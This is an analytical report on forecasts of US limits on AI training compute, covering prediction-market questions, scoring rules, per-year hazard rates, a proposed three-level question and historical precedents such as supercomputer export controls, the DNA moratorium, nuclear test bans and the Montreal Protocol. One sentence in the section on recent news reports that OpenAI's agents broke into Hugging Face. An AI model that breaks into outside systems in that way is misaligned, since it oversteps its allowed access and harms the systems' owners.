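In *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), Metaculus asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 1e26 FLOP. The question opened in February 2024, when Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above almost exactly that level. The community forecast reached 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, so it settled as neither Yes nor No and nobody received a score.

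President Trump revoked the order on the same day. Metaculus does not appear to have published why it annulled the question, but it was probably because the government no longer had a procedure for deciding which models had passed the threshold. Forecasters had expected a model to pass it, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 did so a month after the revocation, but there was no official finding, which the question required.

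Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) was about whether a president would revoke or substantially change the order before November 2028, and the community put the chance at 89%. Both forecasts could have been right if the revocation had come late enough, but forecasters who took both seriously should have worried that the first question would lose its basis.

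The revocation had a different effect on a third question. Metaculus' *Will the FLOPs thresholds outlined in the US Executive Order* (2024) was about when the government would update the order's thresholds. It settled as No for 2025 and as Yes for 2026 and every later deadline, apparently because Metaculus counted abolishing the thresholds as updating them. The two people who had made forecasts may well have expected a new number.

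A writer can reduce the risk that a question ends without a result by naming a second source of proof or a default answer. If the question about 1e26 FLOP had used Epoch AI's estimates as a fallback, it would probably have settled as Yes. If the default had been No in the absence of an official finding, it would have settled as No.

Conditional questions are designed to be annulled if their condition isn't met. Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026* paired two forecasts of when AI systems would be able to develop AI software, one assuming that the United States limited compute capacity before 2026 and the other assuming that it did not. The United States set no limit by then, so Metaculus annulled the first. Nobody can ever check the accuracy of that forecast, although it is the one a government considering a limit would most want to check.

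### How platforms score forecasts

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score. For a question with a Yes or No answer, its simplest form is

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Some platforms add the scores for Yes and No together, which doubles every figure.

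Under this rule, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a compute cap. The table shows the average score they should expect from different answers.

| Forecast | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 | 0.13 |

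The Brier score, where lower is better, is a weak test of forecasts about unlikely events, such as a compute cap within the next few years. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 10%, but reporting 0% is only 0.01 worse. If one forecaster says 2% and another says 6%, they disagree threefold about the risk. Each time the event doesn't happen, the first scores better by 0.0032. Each time it happens, the first scores worse by 0.0768, which is 24 times as much. The two would tie over 25 such questions with a single Yes, and nobody has written that many independent questions about compute caps.

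Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Its baseline score gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty that proves correct. A forecast of 1% for something that happens scores about −564.

High scores can also reflect easy questions. On the part of the "party to" question that closed at the start of 2025, the Metaculus community had a baseline score of 98.2, because almost everyone knew that the two countries would not join an AI treaty that year. Its peer score, which compares a forecast with those of other users, was only 1.0. RAND also accounted for easy questions, by ranking its forecasters on a relative Brier score.

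RAND's archive shows the last crowd forecast before each question closed, which was 1% for the question on federal legislation in 2025. A low forecast was easy to make by late December, because Congress had clearly run out of time. A forecast from the spring would be a better test of foresight.

### Why a deadline in 2050 teaches so little

The Metaculus question on compute capacity opened in May 2022 and closes on 31 December 2049. It can settle as Yes as soon as the United States limits capacity, but it cannot settle as No until it closes. A forecaster who says 5% may therefore have to wait until 2050 for credit that one who says 80% could get at any time.

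Forecasters also have little reason to update their answers when the news changes. According to haukurth's page, the question had 100 forecasters in September 2024 and only 106 after the 2026 version had closed. The forecast has stayed at about 40%, and it may therefore reflect mostly old opinions.

Suppose a bettor thinks a moratorium has a 5% chance of happening when the price on Manifold is 23%. A bet on No costs 77 units of play money and pays 100 if no moratorium happens, so the expected payout is 95. The expected gain is 23%, or about 3% a year over seven years. The same mispricing on a question that closed next month would earn 23% in a month. Skilled bettors would therefore mostly bet on shorter questions and leave the long question's price uncorrected.

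Even questions with moderately long time horizons are slow to provide feedback. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had settled unambiguously, and more than a third still had no clear answer.

One remedy is to find early events that would change people's minds about the distant outcome. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried this in *Conditional Trees* for the risk that AI causes human extinction. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 people with exceptional forecasting records, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly shift the participants' views. They then estimated how much information each answer would provide about the final outcome.

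The method would suit compute limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a cap by 2050 a 15% chance, but would say 40% if Congress required licences for large runs by 2028 and 12% if it did not. These figures imply that the forecaster gives such a law about an 11% chance, because 0.11 × 40 + 0.89 × 12 is about 15. In 2028 everyone could see whether Congress had required licences, and the forecaster would have to move the 2050 forecast to 40% or 12%, or explain why not.

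### A question with three levels

A question writer can avoid much of the confusion about how strict a restriction must be by publishing several versions together. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026* had seven, and its forecasts ranged from 89% for denying models to some entities down to 3% for denying them to everyone, with only secret licences or none at all. A single question about "restricting" transfers could have meant almost any of these.

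A question about training compute could have three levels, matching the narrow, middle and broad definitions of a limit. It might read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will a new US federal rule take effect that limits the computing power available for training AI? Such a limit can be defined in three ways, each broader than the last. Under **Ceiling**, a rule counts if it forbids training runs above a stated amount of compute, or limits the AI hardware that one owner or site may hold or run. Under **Permission**, a rule also counts if developers need government approval, which officials can refuse, before they train above a stated amount of compute. Under **Indirect**, a rule also counts if it restricts the supply of AI chips, rented computing power or data-centre capacity. Under all three definitions, the rule must be a legally binding law, regulation or executive order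 that covers a general class of companies or countries. An order about named companies or models does not count, nor does a change that mainly loosens an existing rule. A rule counts once it has taken effect, even if the government later repeals it. The official text determines the answer. A threshold in chip-hours or dollars counts if it serves as a measure of compute, but a threshold based on a model's abilities does not. If the text is unclear, the answer is No unless two of three judges, whom the platform names when the question opens, decide otherwise.

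Any rule that meets one level also meets the looser ones, so the probabilities can only stay the same or rise from ceiling to permission to indirect. A forecaster who gives 10% for permission and 6% for indirect has made a mistake.

The criteria do not depend on any existing law, so a new president could not make the question unanswerable by revoking one. They also avoid the RAND question's ambiguity about entities. A rule against a single country can count because that country's companies are a general class, but a letter to Anthropic cannot.

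To test the wording, the table applies the question's criteria to five real events from 2026, as if the question had covered that year.

| Event | Ceiling | Permission | Indirect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No | No | Named models, and no limit on computing power |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | No | No | No | A request about a finished model |
| Executive Order 14409 on testing | No | No | No | Voluntary |
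| New York's moratorium on data-centre permits | No | No | No | A state's decision |
| November rule on rented chips | No | No | Yes | A licence for supplying computing power to a class of companies |

The first three are fairly easy. The June order's early end does not affect the answer, because the order never limited compute. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports criticism that the executive order offered performative reassurance and changed little about how companies release models. Even a much more effective testing programme would count as a No unless officials could use it to refuse permission for training.

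The answer can depend on which governments the question counts. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on data-centre permits in the summer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). If state rules counted, this would be a second Yes at the indirect level. But counting such rules would make that level much less informative, because dozens of local authorities restrict data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. A writer interested in those rules would do better to ask about them separately.

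The November rule settles only the indirect level as Yes, because it requires a licence for the hardware and not for the training run.

None of the five events tests the boundary between a ceiling and a licence, so the writer has to test it with proposals. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop a company's training run, but it would get a No at every level because it would concern a particular company's model. The pause that Sanders and Casar want is harder to classify, because if the law defined advanced AI by what it can do, the answer would be No even though all advanced training had stopped. Many forecasters would find that absurd, and a writer who agreed with them could count any general ban on frontier training as a ceiling. Forecasters would then be estimating whether governments will stop frontier training by any means, not just by limiting compute.

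## What have forecasters predicted, and were they right?

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States would limit computing capacity before 2050 at about 40%. In September 2025, they had given a 0.6% chance of a limit before 2026, and none came. No government has yet capped its own developers' compute, so forecasters who thought a cap unlikely in the short term have been right. But those forecasts were easy to get right, so they are little help in judging the 40% forecast for 2050.

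Manifold's play-money traders have often put the chances higher. In 2024 their prices implied a 19% chance that the United States or China would enact a moratorium on training large language models by the end of that year (*Will the US implement a policy for rapid shutdown*). In 2026 their prices implied about an even chance that the United States would require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028 (*Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*).

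On Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet real money on contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. People conventionally read a price of 17 cents as a 17% chance, according to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026). One Kalshi contract pays if a federal law forbids AI models, limits how developers train them, or restricts their use or export. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* put the chance at 32% in March 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed that it had fallen to 17% in June. A compute cap would probably count, but so would a ban on chatbots in customer service, so the chance of a cap must be well below 17%.

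In May, Polymarket traders gave the US a 30% chance of enacting an AI safety bill before 2027, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. The table also includes a figure from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

| Question | Platform | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits computing capacity before 2026 | Metaculus | 43 | 0.6% (September 2025) | No |
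| US limits computing capacity before 2050 | Metaculus | 106 | 42% (October 2024), 40% (June 2026) | Open |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus | 144 | 9% (June 2026) | Open |
| US restricts large training runs before 2025 | Manifold | 80 | 5% (2024) | No |
| US or China enacts a moratorium on training language models by end of 2024 | Manifold | Not given | 19% (2024) | Did not happen |
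| A developed country limits training compute by 2026 | Manifold | Not given | 21% (2024), 17% (December 2025) | None has |
| US requires a licence for frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | Not given | 49% (2026) | Open |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034 | Manifold | 9 | 23% (March 2026) | Open |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND | Not given | 1% (December 2025) | None in time |
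| Federal law restricting AI models before 2027 | Kalshi | Not given | 32% (March 2026), 17% (June 2026) | Open |
| US AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | Not given | 30% (May 2026) | Open |

Forecasters think duties such as testing and incident reporting are much more likely than limits. In 2026 Manifold traders gave an 83% chance to compulsory incident reports by 2028 and 82% to compulsory testing. Metaculus forecasters gave 85% to cybersecurity laws for powerful AI by 2030. The 49% for licences looks too high, because the same Manifold traders gave only 16% to a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027. An existing department could issue the licences, but Congress would have to give it the power, or the president would have to find that power in an existing law.

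### What the forecasts imply per year

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as hazard rates. If the yearly chance h stays the same for n years, the chance P that the event happens at some point is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n, so h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

On 4 June 2026 the 2050 question had 23.6 years left, and 1 − 0.601^(1/23.6) is about 2.1%.

| Forecast | Years left | Implied rate per year |
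|---|---|---|
| US capacity limit before 2050, 39.9% | 23.6 | 2.1% |
| US-China agreement before 2029, 9% | 2.6 | 3.6% |
| International moratorium before 2034, 23% | 7.8 | 3.3% |
| US licence requirement by 2028, 49% | At most 3 | At least 20% |

It seems odd that the forecast chance per year is higher for an agreement between two rival governments (3.6%) than for a limit that needs only one of them (2.1%). If those rates held, the chance of an agreement by 2050 would be 58%, and the chance of a limit by the end of 2028 would be only about 5%.

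Both forecasts can be right, because they are about different events. The two governments could agree on capability thresholds without limiting hardware, and the United States could limit hardware without China. If any agreement would include a limit on American hardware, the 9% would be part of the 40%, and the yearly chance from 2029 to 2049 would have to be about 2%. But the yearly chance would then be highest before 2029, entirely within Trump's term, which is hard to believe given his opposition to slowing AI.

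The 2050 forecast depends little on the next few years. Someone who thought a capacity limit was impossible before 2029 would still reach the same 40% by assuming a 2.4% chance each year after that. Trump's views are therefore a strong reason for a low 2028 forecast but a weak one for a low 2050 forecast.

Metaculus forecasters also disagree widely with each other. In December 2024 the Metaculus forecast was 42%, with a range of 22% to 60%. Such ranges normally cover the middle half of forecasters, so even within that half the implied rates ran from 1% to 3.6% a year.

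A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall slowly as time passes if nothing else changes, and the 2050 forecast fell almost exactly as expected. Metaculus recorded 41.9% in October 2024, which implies a 2.1% chance each year. The same rate gives 39.8% for June 2026, when the actual forecast was 39.9%. Between those dates, Trump won an election and revoked Executive Order 14110. Forecasters may have decided that these events made no difference to the outcome by 2050, but only six more people had joined the question, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

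Metaculus forecasts of whether the United States and China will be party to an AI treaty also barely changed between October 2024, before the election, and July 2025. The October forecasts were 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. The July forecasts imply a chance of about 4.6% a year until 2030 and 3% a year in the following decade. A declining rate fits Barnett's view that the chance to restrain AI may expire. But no government has begun to negotiate such a treaty, and negotiations take time, which is a reason to expect a low rate at first.

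### Two conditional forecasts that do not fit the 40%

Metaculus also has a conditional version of the 2050 question. In July 2025, 52 forecasters gave a capacity limit a 30% chance if machines match human intelligence by 2040 and a 15% chance if they do not. The forecasters apparently expect more capable AI to push the government to act.

If q is the chance of parity by 2040, the overall chance of a limit must be

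P = 0.30q + 0.15(1 − q).

The unconditional forecast of 40% is inconsistent with the two conditional forecasts, because it should lie between them but is well above both. If the chance of parity is 60%, the conditional forecasts imply an unconditional probability of 24%. Even if parity were certain, they would imply only 30%. A Metaculus copy from December 2024 shows one of the conditional forecasts at 35%, which was also below the unconditional forecast at the time.

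The three answers would be a mistake if one person had given them all, but they come from different groups at different dates, and about half as many people forecast the pair as the main question. Medians can also be inconsistent when every individual is consistent, but only if some people think parity would make a limit less likely. Some might well think so, for instance because a government that had such AI would not want to give it up.

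The forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, but the 40% is much less reliable than it looks. If the conditional forecasts are the better ones, the chance of a limit by 2050 is between 15% and 30%, or between 0.7% and 1.5% a year. There is a modest reason to prefer these forecasts, because people who answer a conditional question have to think about why a government would act. However, fewer people answered the conditional questions.

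Twelve Metaculus forecasters expected AI systems to become able to develop AI software in July 2028 if the United States limited compute before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not. The 15-month difference is only a rough estimate of the delay a limit would cause, because a government that limited compute so early would probably have seen something alarming, and AI might then be further along than in the other case.

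### How accurate were the short-term forecasts?

At least six questions on AI restrictions or regulation have formally resolved No. Two of them, the capacity question for 2026 and Manifold's question on large training runs, were about limits on American compute or training. The others were about a US-China treaty before 2025, Chinese access to American cloud computing, and two versions of American AI regulation. Metaculus forecasters put the cloud question, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), at 1%. The treaty question was also at 1% three months before its deadline.

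The crowds' Brier scores are excellent, but answering 0% to every question would have scored better than all of them.

All six questions could also have resolved No even if each event had quite a high probability. If the events were independent and each had a 20% chance, none of the six would happen about a quarter of the time. Even at 40% each, none would happen about once in 20 times. But the events were not independent, since the same few politicians could have brought about several of them.

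The No outcomes are even less useful for judging the long forecast. About four and a half years passed between the opening of the 2050 question in May 2022 and December 2026. If the chance of a limit was 2.1% a year, the chance of seeing none in that time was 91%. If it was 0.5% a year, the chance was 98%. Someone who believed in the lower rate in 2022 should be only slightly more confident in it now.

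An approaching deadline also explains some large drops in the forecasts. On 31 July 2025, RAND forecasters gave new or expanded American export controls on AI a 56% chance before the end of the year. With 26 days left they gave 10%, but the forecast would have fallen to 13% by then even if the daily chance of new controls had stayed constant. In Manifold's *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report*, the probability of a rule requiring large buyers of AI chips to report their use fell from 18% in July 2025 to 3% that December. The passing of time explains almost all of that fall too.

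The Kalshi contract on a federal AI law fell from 32% in March 2026 to 17% in June. The shorter time left would have lowered it only to about 25%, so traders had also become more pessimistic about Congress. They have been right so far, as Congress had passed none of the main AI bills by early December.

The platforms also disagreed about 2025, and RAND's forecasters did better than Manifold's traders. In December 2025, Manifold traders gave a 7% chance to a federal law before 2026 that would substantially slow AI progress. RAND's crowd gave 1% to any federal law that substantively regulated AI, a much easier condition to meet. Real-money traders agreed with RAND's crowd, pricing a contract on a federal AI law in 2025 at 1 cent that month, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. The contract did not count the law Trump had signed in May 2025 against publishing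 intimate images without consent, although AI can create such images.

Manifold's 17% chance of a limit in any developed country looks too high for the same reason. That month, traders gave an American capacity limit before 2026 a 1.5% chance, and no other developed country was close to adopting one. Some traders may have taken "by 2026" to mean the end of 2026, which would make their estimate more understandable but still too high.

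### Events that forecasters thought unlikely

The earlier No outcomes were a poor guide to 2026. In June, traders gave a 13% chance that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI training or development for safety reasons before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic later postponed the main training of its next model. By 10 October, traders gave Anthropic alone a 40% chance of pausing training that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

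These pauses were voluntary, so they are not limits under any of the three definitions. Some indirect limits also arrived sooner than many forecasters expected. In June, 145 Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that the United States or the EU would restrict data centres' access to the electricity grid before September. Texas paused grid approvals in August, which would resolve the question as Yes if one state's decision counts.

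In June, Kalshi traders saw a 54% chance that an American state would enact a data-centre moratorium in 2026, according to CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026). New York's governor then imposed a moratorium on data-centre permits. The contract requires a moratorium to have "become law", so whether hers counts could depend on its legal form.

A forecasting question that resolves No by an early deadline is weak evidence that a government won't act later. Forecasters were right that the United States would not restrict Chinese developers' access to American cloud computing before 2025. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department took a closely related step and restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

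An event with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight, so one surprise does not show that the traders were wrong. But these cases suggest that forecasts about ceilings are a poor guide to other restraints. In June, 111 forecasters on Metaculus gave the US government a 23% chance of taking control of an AI company or project before 2029, two and a half times the chance they gave an agreement with China. A government that controlled a company could stop its training without limiting anyone else's.

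### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Many of these markets have so few traders that one person with an unusual opinion can move the price a long way. The market on the international moratorium, which was at 23%, had nine traders. Manifold's *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?*, which was at 20% in May 2026, had five.

Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* covers laws with safety requirements that could stop developers training or deploying a model. In April 2025 its four traders gave such a law a 34% chance of being in force before 2026, and none was. They also gave it a 69% chance before 2029 but only 66% before 2030, which can't both be right because any law in force before 2029 would also be in force before 2030. Their chances for a law before 2031 and for a later law or none added up to 105% instead of 100%. With real money and more traders,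 somebody would probably have profited by correcting these errors.

Betting real money does little to improve a forecast when few people bet. By early June, traders had put $7,100 into Kalshi's contract on a federal law in 2026, including $31 in the previous 24 hours. Polymarket's contract on data-centre moratoriums had 260 traders and about $38,000 in volume, according to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*. By comparison, The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports that people bet more than $1.4 billion on the midterms.

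Even the busiest prediction markets are sometimes wrong. Traders gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of winning Brazil's presidential election and Francesca Hong 95% in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and both lost. A few upsets will happen even when the odds are accurate, so it is better to judge the markets over many elections. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined Kalshi's odds in 645 primaries and, according to HR NEWS, found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than the odds implied.

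If the same bias affected the 9% for a US-China agreement, the true probability would be about 12%. But the group campaigns on the subject, and primaries are very different from treaties. On questions with distant deadlines, which skilled bettors mostly avoid, the odds may instead be too high. Too few questions about compute limits have been resolved to show which error is larger.

The forecasters are also self-selected. People who spend time on questions about AI regulation are probably more worried about AI than the average politician, and may expect governments to share their concern. A panel selected by someone else would be a useful check. The Forecasting Research Institute has one, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. But its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* lists AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure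 as topics, and doesn't list legal limits on compute.

The main Metaculus figures date from 4 June 2026. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, Amodei has called for slower progress, Democrats have won Congress, and Trump and Xi have met twice and agreed to talks but not to a limit. Even without any news, the 9% forecast for a US-China agreement would have fallen to about 7% by early December because less time remained. A forecaster who thinks the autumn's events made an agreement more likely should therefore adjust upwards from 7%.

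## What do past restrictions on other technologies suggest?

No country has capped the computing power used to train AI, but governments have restricted other technologies that people considered dangerous, including nuclear tests, genetic engineering and fast computers. Forecasters can use the share of such cases that led to a strict limit as a base rate for AI.

What past restrictions suggest depends largely on which cases are comparable. Training a frontier model resembles a hazardous experiment, but it is also a very profitable business, and governments have been far more willing to stop experiments than businesses.

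### A workshop that started from history

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online forecasting workshop that used this method. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to make AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States developed such a system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government controlled when development started and stopped, and acquired the finished model.

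The organisers had sorted 35 past American innovations into five reference classes and worked out how often the government had led the project.

| Reference class | Led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Advanced AI arguably belongs to all five classes, so a forecaster could start with an estimate anywhere from 23% to 78%. A simple statistical model that gave the classes equal weight produced 59%, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%.

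The participants first made their estimates alone and wrote down their reasons. They then read each other's answers under pseudonyms, saw the historical data, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. The organisers averaged the final answers instead of pressing for a consensus. The average was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

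Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, but mostly by small amounts. They stayed well below 59%, partly because they expected the government to prefer private development and thought the system might arrive before officials could organise a project. The workshop did not ask about compute limits, but using historical cases to forecast a cap raises the same difficulty.

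### Supercomputer exports

American controls on supercomputer exports are the closest precedent in subject matter, because they also relied on a measure of computing power. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them for military purposes.

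In January 1996 the threshold for civilian buyers in these countries was 7,000 MTOPS. President Clinton raised it to 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records that he announced an increase to 85,000 less than five months later. In January 2002 President Bush announced an increase to 190,000, about 27 times the threshold of six years earlier. A single H100 chip can perform thousands of times more operations per second than the 2002 limit, although the two speeds are not measured in quite the same way.

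Congress had tried to make it harder to raise export control thresholds. A 1998 law required the president to give Congress a report justifying each increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that presidents had raised the thresholds several times without adequate justification.

The controls also had a technical flaw, because they applied to individual machines. By 2000, people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold for a single machine. GAO called the controls ineffective for this reason. The unit also became outdated, and the Commerce Department replaced it in 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had inflated the scores of processors working with short numbers.

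A cap on training compute would, in principle, avoid the problem with clusters because it would count a run's operations across all machines. But companies would probably press even harder for a higher limit, since the supercomputer rule cost them some foreign sales, whereas a cap would restrict their main product. The rule also never limited the computers that Americans could use within the United States, so it is better evidence of how computing thresholds become outdated than of whether the US government would restrict its own companies.

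### Limits on biological research

Biologists have sometimes stopped dangerous work before any government told them to. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared some of the new organisms might spread disease. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

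The conference replaced the moratorium with guidelines. Scher and colleagues note that these barred some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, but *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that the conference also recommended continuing the research. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made its own guidelines a condition of funding. It relaxed most of them over the next few years, as experience suggested that the work was safer than people had feared.

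AI researchers have worries about new and poorly understood risks similar to those that led biologists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but much more money is at stake in AI. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974, so few companies had a reason to object to the pause.

The US government took nearly three years to pause funding for risky virus research. In late 2011, news spread that two teams had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Critics warned that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. In December 2017 the government replaced it with case-by-case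 review, which resembles licensing more than a ban. President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous virus research in May 2025, so his opposition to slowing AI does not extend to every technology.

Human reproductive cloning was easier to restrict, since it had little commercial or military value and most people found it repugnant. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks, and many countries later banned it outright, but the US Congress never did. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not, largely because the parties disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. The Food and Drug Administration said in 1998 that anyone attempting to clone a person would need its permission, though some lawyers doubt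 that it has this authority.

In all three cases the American government relied mainly on its control of research funding. That control would have little effect on frontier AI companies, which pay for their own training runs. To stop those runs, the government would need a new law or an existing legal power over private companies, as it did with cloning.

### Nuclear tests and other arms limits

Nuclear testing resembles frontier AI training in that both have military value and involve rival countries. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm grew, but it took until August 1963 for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to sign a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

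The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, partly because the governments could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. The treaty banned the tests that governments could detect from a distance, much as a high compute cap would ban training runs large enough to detect that way.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit resembles a compute cap. Both governments said they would observe it, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990. Much of the delay came from disputes over how to verify compliance, because scientists had to estimate an explosion's size from distant seismic measurements. Outside estimates of training compute are also rough, so a government could similarly accuse a rival of breaking a cap without being able to prove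 it.

Limits on militarily valuable technology can also end abruptly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews several treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships and their guns. It lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. In both cases, a major power left because it wanted to build what the treaty restricted.

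In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that rivals will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's advantage. A treaty that fixed each country's share of AI chips at today's level could fail for the same reason.

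### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these limits. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. A 1985 international convention mostly committed countries to research. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that year, and governments agreed on binding limits in Montreal in 1987. Finke reports that 197 parties have ratified the protocol and none has withdrawn.

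Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI organisation, cites the move to hydrofluorocarbons as a precedent. Chemical companies could sell the replacements, so the restrictions on CFCs did not threaten to put them out of business. CFCs also had little military value, and after 1985 anyone could see the damage in satellite images.

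AI companies limited by a compute cap could turn to better algorithms and data, much as manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals, which would make the cap less costly. But CFC replacements did much less damage to the ozone layer, while a more efficient training method can produce the same dangerous model. Unlike CFCs, frontier AI also has great military value, and its worst predicted harms have not happened.

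The original Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and governments later tightened it into a phase-out. They would also have to tighten a compute cap as training methods improved. But governments can also loosen a limit when the technology is valuable and foreign competitors can supply it, as the United States did with its export threshold for supercomputers.

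The last column of the table shows whether the United States restricted private activity directly, without relying on research funding, within five years of the first clear warning.

| Case | Warning to rule | Did rivals join? | Duration | Direct limit on private activity in five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer exports | No clear warning date | Partly, through export agreements | Decades, with rising thresholds | No, only on exports |
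| Recombinant DNA | 2 years | Many countries adopted similar rules | Relaxed within a few years | No, funding condition |
| Virus research | 3 years | No | 3 years | No, funding pause |
| Human cloning | Weeks for funding | Many countries banned it | Still restricted | No ban, but the FDA required permission |
| Nuclear tests | 9 years | Soviet Union yes, China no | Over 60 years | No |
| CFCs | 4 years in the US, 13 for the treaty | Yes | Still in force | Yes |

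### Technologies that nobody restricted

These six cases were all chosen because someone imposed a limit, so they make restrictions look more common than they are. Longer lists have the same problem. Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, rejected or abandoned a technology, although many need closer study. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) uses this history to argue that restraint is more plausible than it may seem, since people gave up technologies that others had considered inevitable. The history is good evidence that restraint is possible, but to calculate how often it happens, one would also have to count the technologies that caused similar alarm and went ahead anyway.

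The workshop on government-led AI could reasonably leave out technologies that nobody had developed, because its question assumed that someone would develop the technology. A question about compute limits does not assume that there will be a limit.

Some technologies have also stalled without a ban. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) as examples. Geoengineering is not explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even research. Ordinary safety rules, lawsuits or local opposition to data centres could similarly slow AI, but a forecasting question about a cap on training compute would still resolve No.

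### A worked estimate for 2027 to 2031

The following estimate shows one way a forecaster could combine these cases, though several of its numbers are guesses. It estimates the probability that a new federal rule capping American companies' training compute or hardware (the narrow definition) will take effect between January 2027 and December 2031.

Each case covers the five years after the first warning, or the time until the government directly restricted private activity, if that came sooner. Supercomputer exports have no clear warning date, so they count as five years without such a restriction. Only the CFC case led to one, after four years. That is one restriction in 29 combined years, or about 3.4% a year.

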